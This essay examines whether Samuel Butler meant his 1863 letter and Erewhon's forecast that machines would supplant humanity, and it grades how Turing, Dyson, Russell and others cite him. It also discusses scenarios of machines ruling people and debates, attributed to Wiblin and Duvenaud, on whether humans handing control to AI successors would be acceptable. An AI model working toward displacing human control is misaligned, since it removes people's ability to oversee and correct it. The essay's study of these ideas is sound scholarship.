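Wiblin asked why it would be bad for humans to lose control if what replaced them was good. Someone who believes that some things are valuable whatever people think, or that the preferences of conscious machines count as much as ours, might not mind handing over control. This is close to Sutton's position. Duvenaud answered that it would be very surprising if the best possible future required everyone now alive to die or have a terrible time. People who stay in control can still decide to create good successors, but if competition forces the outcome, they may get "locust-like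 beings" that want growth for its own sake.

The Erewhonian author's only answer to people who looked forward to kind masters was that they disgusted him. He could have argued that people who keep control can always hand it to such masters later, but can't take it back once they have.

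## Do the people who cite Butler read him accurately?

Most people who cite Butler as a prophet of AI assume that he believed what he wrote about machines, but he said more than once that he didn't. On 11 May 1872, about six weeks after *Erewhon* came out, he wrote to Charles Darwin that the idea that machines are about to supplant the human race was an "obviously absurd theory" (Darwin Correspondence Project, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*). He said he had first worked it out "for mere fun" and had put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make nonsense plausible.

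Samuel Butler's target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Joseph Butler, an Anglican bishop. The bishop defended Christian belief by comparing it with what people already accept about nature. He argued, for example, that since worms turn into flies and birds hatch into a new world, people may well survive death. The Erewhonian author reasons in much the same way when he says that consciousness once came from a cooling ball of rock, so it may come from machines too.

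Butler told Darwin he hadn't explained the joke because the novel was already as heretical as readers would bear, an explanation would have spoiled the argument's plausibility, and he thought the chapters funnier without one. He compared them to advertisements that read "Who is Griffiths?" to make people curious. A month later, in the preface to the second edition, Butler told the public much less. He denied any wish to reduce Darwin's theory to an absurdity. He said he was surprised that no reviewer had spotted the book that "such an example of the specious misuse of analogy" seemed to be aimed at, but he wouldn't name it.

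Butler had a motive for playing down the chapters in 1872, because he admired Darwin and feared he had offended him. By the time he published *Unconscious Memory* in 1880, he had fallen out with Darwin and had no reason to flatter him, but he still described the forecast as entertainment. He says he came to it by wondering whether living things were only very intricate mechanisms. A kitten thinks a moving shoelace is alive because it can't see what moves it, and a cat will pounce on a clockwork mouse. Perhaps, he thought, a man was a kind of toy mouse that ran for seventy or eighty years. If so, a machine could in time become as alive as a man, and this thought led to the 1863 letter.

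Butler soon felt that he would have to give up this line of thought, despite the "plenty of amusement" in it. He turned to a view he believed in more, that machines are limbs that people make and carry outside their bodies. He still thought this the best way of looking at machines when he wrote *Erewhon* in 1870 and 1871. But he gave it only a couple of pages there, partly because he had lost his copy of the article that set it out and partly because "there was more amusement in the other view".

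So Butler gave most of the space to the theory he didn't believe. He probably exaggerated when he told Darwin that the joke was "without a particle of serious meaning", since by his own account it grew out of a serious question about what life is. He admits that he can't remember exactly what his position was in 1863, and he dates the article about limbs to within weeks of the letter, although the one that survives appeared two years later. But that article confirms his main point, because it rejects the forecast seven years before the novel came out.

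### The article he wrote on tea

"Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly "drunken night thoughts") appeared in *The Press* on 29 July 1865 and is reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a posthumous collection of Butler's New Zealand journalism. The narrator drinks a glass of hot whisky and water late at night and falls into a prophetic dream. Butler apparently sent the article with a note, reproduced by Darwin Online, saying that he had written hardly a sentence without deliberation and had done it "upon tea, not upon whiskey". He had therefore presented his considered opinion as a drunken dream, although he had used a sober letter to the editor for the theory he thought absurd.

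The article starts by claiming that only humans have designed their own limbs. In Butler's account, an ape picked up a stick, and after carrying sticks for millions of years its descendants got used to walking upright. They also used the stick to beat their younger brothers, and then as a lever, which taught them that they could command limbs outside their bodies. Their hands gave them more things to examine, and their minds grew. The bee has no proper hands and never learned to add limbs, so its civilisation barely changes. People keep changing because each generation is born among the tools of the last. Butler calls us "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship".

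Butler then corrects Cellarius, without mentioning that Cellarius was his own pseudonym. He says it is "a mistake" to treat machines as animals and "to anticipate their final triumph over mankind". He calls the Rothschilds, the richest bankers of the day, the most astonishing organisms the world has yet seen, because they can command the most limbs. But he adds that he would hardly like to commit himself for good to these remarks about money. In the novel, he gave both the theory and the snobbery about wealth to the Erewhonian who defends machines.

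Butler often argued with himself in print. Early in 1863 a critic in *The Press* attacked a dialogue Butler had written about Darwin. Butler replied as "A. M." and criticised the dialogue himself, because people whose opinion he valued had disliked it. Darwin later told him how much he had enjoyed "the part in which you criticise yourself". *The Press* printed the last A. M. letter nine days after the one signed "Cellarius", so Butler was writing as two characters in the same newspaper that month.

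The Cellarius letter also contains plenty of jokes. In a footnote, a learned friend asks for an example of a useless leftover organ in a machine, and Cellarius offers the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which dates from when pipes had to stand on the table. He says that humans would like nothing better than to see "a fertile union between two steam engines", but that courtship between engines seems a long way off.

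In the *Preface to the Revised Edition* of 1901, Butler openly agrees with one of his Erewhonian philosophers. He explains that this philosopher outlines Butler's own later theory of heredity, which he believes to be "quite sound", and that the article on limbs eventually led him to it. He makes no such comment about the forecast that machines will rule.

### How far scholars think he meant it

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Butler, Samuel* calls the Erewhonian ban on machines a harsh parody and "attempted reductio ad absurdum" of Darwin's theory, "which Butler opposed". Butler denied this reading in his preface. He still believed in the theory in 1872, and his quarrel with Darwin came later.

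Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, thinks the novel is less critical of Darwin than people suppose. He calls it "an exercise in irony" and leaves open how seriously Butler wanted readers to take it. Atmore thinks the passage about a potato that supposedly shows low cunning by growing towards the light is deliberately absurd, and that Butler uses it to show that a thing can act as if it had a purpose without being conscious of one. This reading fits well with what Butler told Darwin, because it points to a flaw that Butler could have planted in a plausible argument.

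Neill (2014), in *The Machinate Literary Animal*, thinks neither Erewhonian speaks for Butler, since each contradicts himself. According to the treatise, nobody can act otherwise than they do, yet its readers set out to change the future. The defender of machines thinks tools raised people above the animals but may also make people degenerate. Neill concludes that Butler was defending common sense, the inherited habits of ordinary people, against grand schemes of every kind.

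Neill is right that Butler makes fun of both Erewhonian writers, the one who attacks machines and the one who defends them. But the theory of inherited habit that she relies on comes from his later books. In *Unconscious Memory* he says he worked it out by about 1874, after *Erewhon*, so the machine chapters can't have expressed it. His own statements also favour the defender, and he could laugh at the man's snobbery while sharing his view of machines. Neill also attributes a passage about foreseeing the future to the defender, when it belongs to the treatise against machines.

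More recently, Allen has described Butler as "a satirist captured by a serious thought". He is referring to the biology books, in which the joke did become a conviction. Butler admits in *Life and Habit* that he wasn't serious about his theory when he began writing about it, and insists that he had since become entirely earnest. The same could have happened with the machines, but Butler's later writing suggests it didn't. He became serious about limbs and about how close living things are to mechanisms, but he dropped the takeover idea.

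*AI singularity fantasies* (2025), a University of British Columbia thesis, compares *Erewhon* with Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and argues that both books help give AI an almost godlike or demonic status, partly through humour. Butler's letter to Darwin can't refute this, because the thesis is about the text's effect, and a joke can strengthen a myth if enough readers take it seriously.

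### Five common claims

The claim that Butler predicted AI is partly accurate. Hale's article for the science news site IFLScience, *In 1863, Samuel Butler Predicted AI Would Rise* (2025), credits him with "unnerving accuracy". Urbanomic's publisher's note, *Samuel Butler*, says he concluded that artificial intelligence would be evolution's next step. The passage that best supports this claim is Cellarius's remark that people are giving machines a power to regulate themselves, which will serve the machines as intellect has served us. Butler certainly described machines with minds that surpass ours. But he had no idea how an engine might think, and he wasn't predicting that his theory about machines would come true, because he called it obviously absurd.

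Butler comes closest to discussing AI in his own voice in *Unconscious Memory*, where he imagines a machine with a suitable action ready for every emergency of life and asks whether it would seem so alive that we would have to call it alive. He is asking how to recognise life and makes no forecast. His machine resembles the one with ready-made responses that Turing dismissed in "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", but nothing else connects the two passages.

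The claim that Butler wanted machines destroyed is wrong. In 1865 he wrote that machines had made people what they are, and he praised the "extended liberty and knowledge" that came from the printing press. The claim is accurate about Cellarius, who calls on every "well-wisher of his species" to destroy machines of all kinds, with "no exceptions made". It is partly accurate about the Erewhonian author, who wants to destroy three centuries of improvements and keep the rest.

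Machines do not take over in *Erewhon*. The treatise's writer expects his country to put "an immediate stop to all further mechanical progress", and it does. The nearest thing to a takeover is his complaint that stokers, miners and coal merchants serve the machines: "what an army of servants do the machines thus employ!" The Erewhonians end this by force. None of the main writers who cite Butler says outright that machines take over in the book, but a listener who knew it only from Turing's lecture could easily think so.

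The letter and the novel share a forecast and many sentences, so the claim that they say the same thing is partly accurate. But the speaker and the remedy are very different, and Butler made the parts he reused bleaker. Cellarius says that machines will feel no jealousy, avarice or ambition. In the novel, even the people who look forward to the machines' rule expect them to govern "with a rod of iron" and to fight one another forever, with human beings doing most of the fighting. Cellarius also says that people will always have charge of the machines' reproduction, though he partly retracts this a few lines later. The complacent Erewhonians say only that the machines will depend on us "in a great measure".

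The claim that Butler described human extinction at the hands of machines is wrong. Cellarius says that man "will continue to exist, nay even to improve", and the only things he expects to become extinct are clocks, because watches will replace them. The novel describes nearly the opposite danger, that people would die out within six weeks if they lost their machines. Both texts do describe humans permanently losing their supremacy, which some definitions of existential risk would count, but Cellarius thinks that people would probably be better off.

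### How the main citers do

The people who cite Butler make different kinds of claim about him, so they can go wrong in different ways.

| Citer | What they take from Butler | The satire | The rival writer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trethowan, 1949 | The Erewhonians guarded themselves against hostile machines | Not mentioned | Dropped | Partly accurate |
| Turing, 1951 | Machines will take control in the way *Erewhon* mentions | Not mentioned | Dropped | Accurate |
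| Dyson, 1997 | Butler foresaw life and mind among machines | Treats him as a serious theorist | Ends up close to his view | Partly accurate |
| Muehlhauser, 2012 | Butler saw an existential risk and recommended relinquishment | Dropped | Dropped | Partly accurate |
| Russell, 2019 | Butler was "of two minds" about machines | Kept | Kept | Partly accurate, and the fullest |
| Press, 2025 | Butler warned us about AI | Dropped | Dropped | Wrong about Butler, partly accurate about the letter |

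Turing cites Butler most accurately because he says so little. He attributes a forecast to a novel that contains it, and he doesn't say that Butler believed it or that it comes true in the story. He omits the rival writer, but that matters less in a half-sentence mention than it would in a history.

Trethowan is also careful in one respect, since he writes of "Butler's Erewhonians" and doesn't claim that Butler agreed with them. He is wrong about the hostility of the machines, which isn't what frightened the Erewhonian author. The Erewhonians are also an odd people to imitate, since Butler's preface calls them very difficult to understand and says that he could almost call them lifelong self-deceivers to their faces. If Butler told Darwin the truth, Trethowan, a monk, was defending the human soul with a parody of a bishop's defence of religion.

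Dyson has the best evidence of what Butler seriously believed. He quotes a line about people doing their best to make machines alive from *Unconscious Memory*, where Butler is explaining his own thinking. Butler did come to believe that the boundary between living and lifeless matter is arbitrary, but in the same chapter he says that he gave up the idea of machines as a rival race for the idea of machines as limbs. Dyson's reading of Butler as a theorist of mind in nature is therefore fair to Butler's views in 1880, but less fair to the 1863 letter, signed Cellarius, that gave Dyson's book its title.

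Muehlhauser quotes accurately, but his summary attributes Cellarius's opinions to Butler. "Relinquishment" is also a mild word for "war to the death". For his timeline, he cut the passage that fits worst with his label of existential risk, in which the machines are kind masters.

Of the six, only Russell tells readers that the book contains a reply and that its narrator laughs at the Erewhonians. His one misattribution, of the line about noiseless bondage, is easy to make. Atmore makes much the same mistake when he uses the complacent people's "rod of iron" as part of the treatise's own case. Russell's description of Butler as "of two minds" is a reasonable guess from the novel alone, but the other documents show that Butler believed one side and enjoyed the other.

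This correction applies even to Taylor and Dorin, who used all of Butler's early writings on machines. They present the fear in *Erewhon* that machines live off people as Butler's own view by 1872. Butler said he wrote that fear for a character and still held his 1865 view himself.

The journalists of January 2025 mostly read Cellarius literally. Jacobs called the letter's warnings "prescient". Hale describes *Erewhon* as satirical but treats the letter as a set of insights. He includes the idea that machines would be kind masters, which Muehlhauser cut, and suggests that people might live happily as AI's pets. But he quotes Cellarius's line about machines that are beyond our power to destroy and leaves out the call to destroy them that comes just before it.

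*Butlerian Jihad* (Johnson, Sivertson and colleagues, 2025), a podcast from the Boston radio station WBUR, cites the novel rather than the letter. Its introduction describes the novel as a prophecy "of sorts" about people becoming subservient to "thinking machines", *Dune*'s term, and credits it to a sheep farmer. Butler was a sheep farmer when he wrote the letter, but by 1865, before the novel was published, he had sold his sheep run and was studying art in London. The words "of sorts" do leave some room for doubt, which the headlines about the letter did not.

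### Does it matter what he meant?

Atmore says that he will take the machine chapters seriously, and that nothing very important in his essay depends on whether Butler did. This is sensible as far as the argument goes, because if owners who keep old engines lose their customers, they do so whether or not Butler was joking when he pointed it out.

But Butler told Darwin that he had made the theory plausible by "distortion" and by departing from scientific method, so anyone who wants to use it should look for the distortion. In the preface, he indicates that it lies in the misuse of analogy. Much of the treatise does depend on comparing machines with living things. It uses the clover and the bee to argue that machines can reproduce, compares a boiler to a stomach, and treats a train's whistle as the beginning of speech. Atmore finds the whistle argument prescient because it predicts that machines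 will communicate without human help. Machines now do so constantly, but that is poor evidence that they are conscious. Hardly anyone thinks an office printer is conscious because it can signal to a computer that it has run out of paper.

But not all the analogies fail. Atmore is wrong that the argument from the cooling Earth requires nature to have worked by different laws in the past, because consciousness could be new even if the laws that produced it stayed the same. The argument is sound if it claims only that something similar could happen again.

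Butler's argument from competition and dependence uses no analogy, so an economist could check every step without knowing any biology. If Butler planted his trick in the analogies, it does not affect this argument, which may be better than he intended.

Butler's opinion of his own theories is a poor guide to their merit in any case. In *Unconscious Memory* he retraces the reasoning behind his book *Life and Habit*. He argued that an old man is the same person as the baby he once was, that the baby could tell its parents "I was you only a few months ago", and that every creature is therefore one person with all its ancestors. This is the same kind of reasoning as the treatise's "Who can draw any line?" Biologists have since abandoned the theory of heredity that Butler built on it in earnest, while serious people now defend a version of the argument about machines, which he meant as a joke.

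The objection to citing Butler is that he lacks the authority writers give him. A headline such as "one man warned us" implies that the steam engines of 1863 alarmed an intelligent observer, but the evidence indicates that they amused him. He also had no relevant expertise, and told Darwin that he was "utterly incapable" of forming a scientific opinion worth a moment's thought.

This objection is right about the headlines, but it doesn't apply to everyone who mentions Butler. A historian can still say that the argument was in print by 1863 and that Turing knew the later version. The objection also counts against people who cite the letter to mock today's fears, as Pessimists Archive does, because Butler can't be an example of panic if he was joking.

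Butler's purpose gives readers a reason to be careful with short quotations. He set out to make an absurdity sound plausible, so how plausible a sentence sounds is weak evidence. A news story that quotes only "Day by day we are becoming more subservient to them" leaves out the reasons given in the novel and the opponent, whom Butler agreed with, who appears a few pages later.
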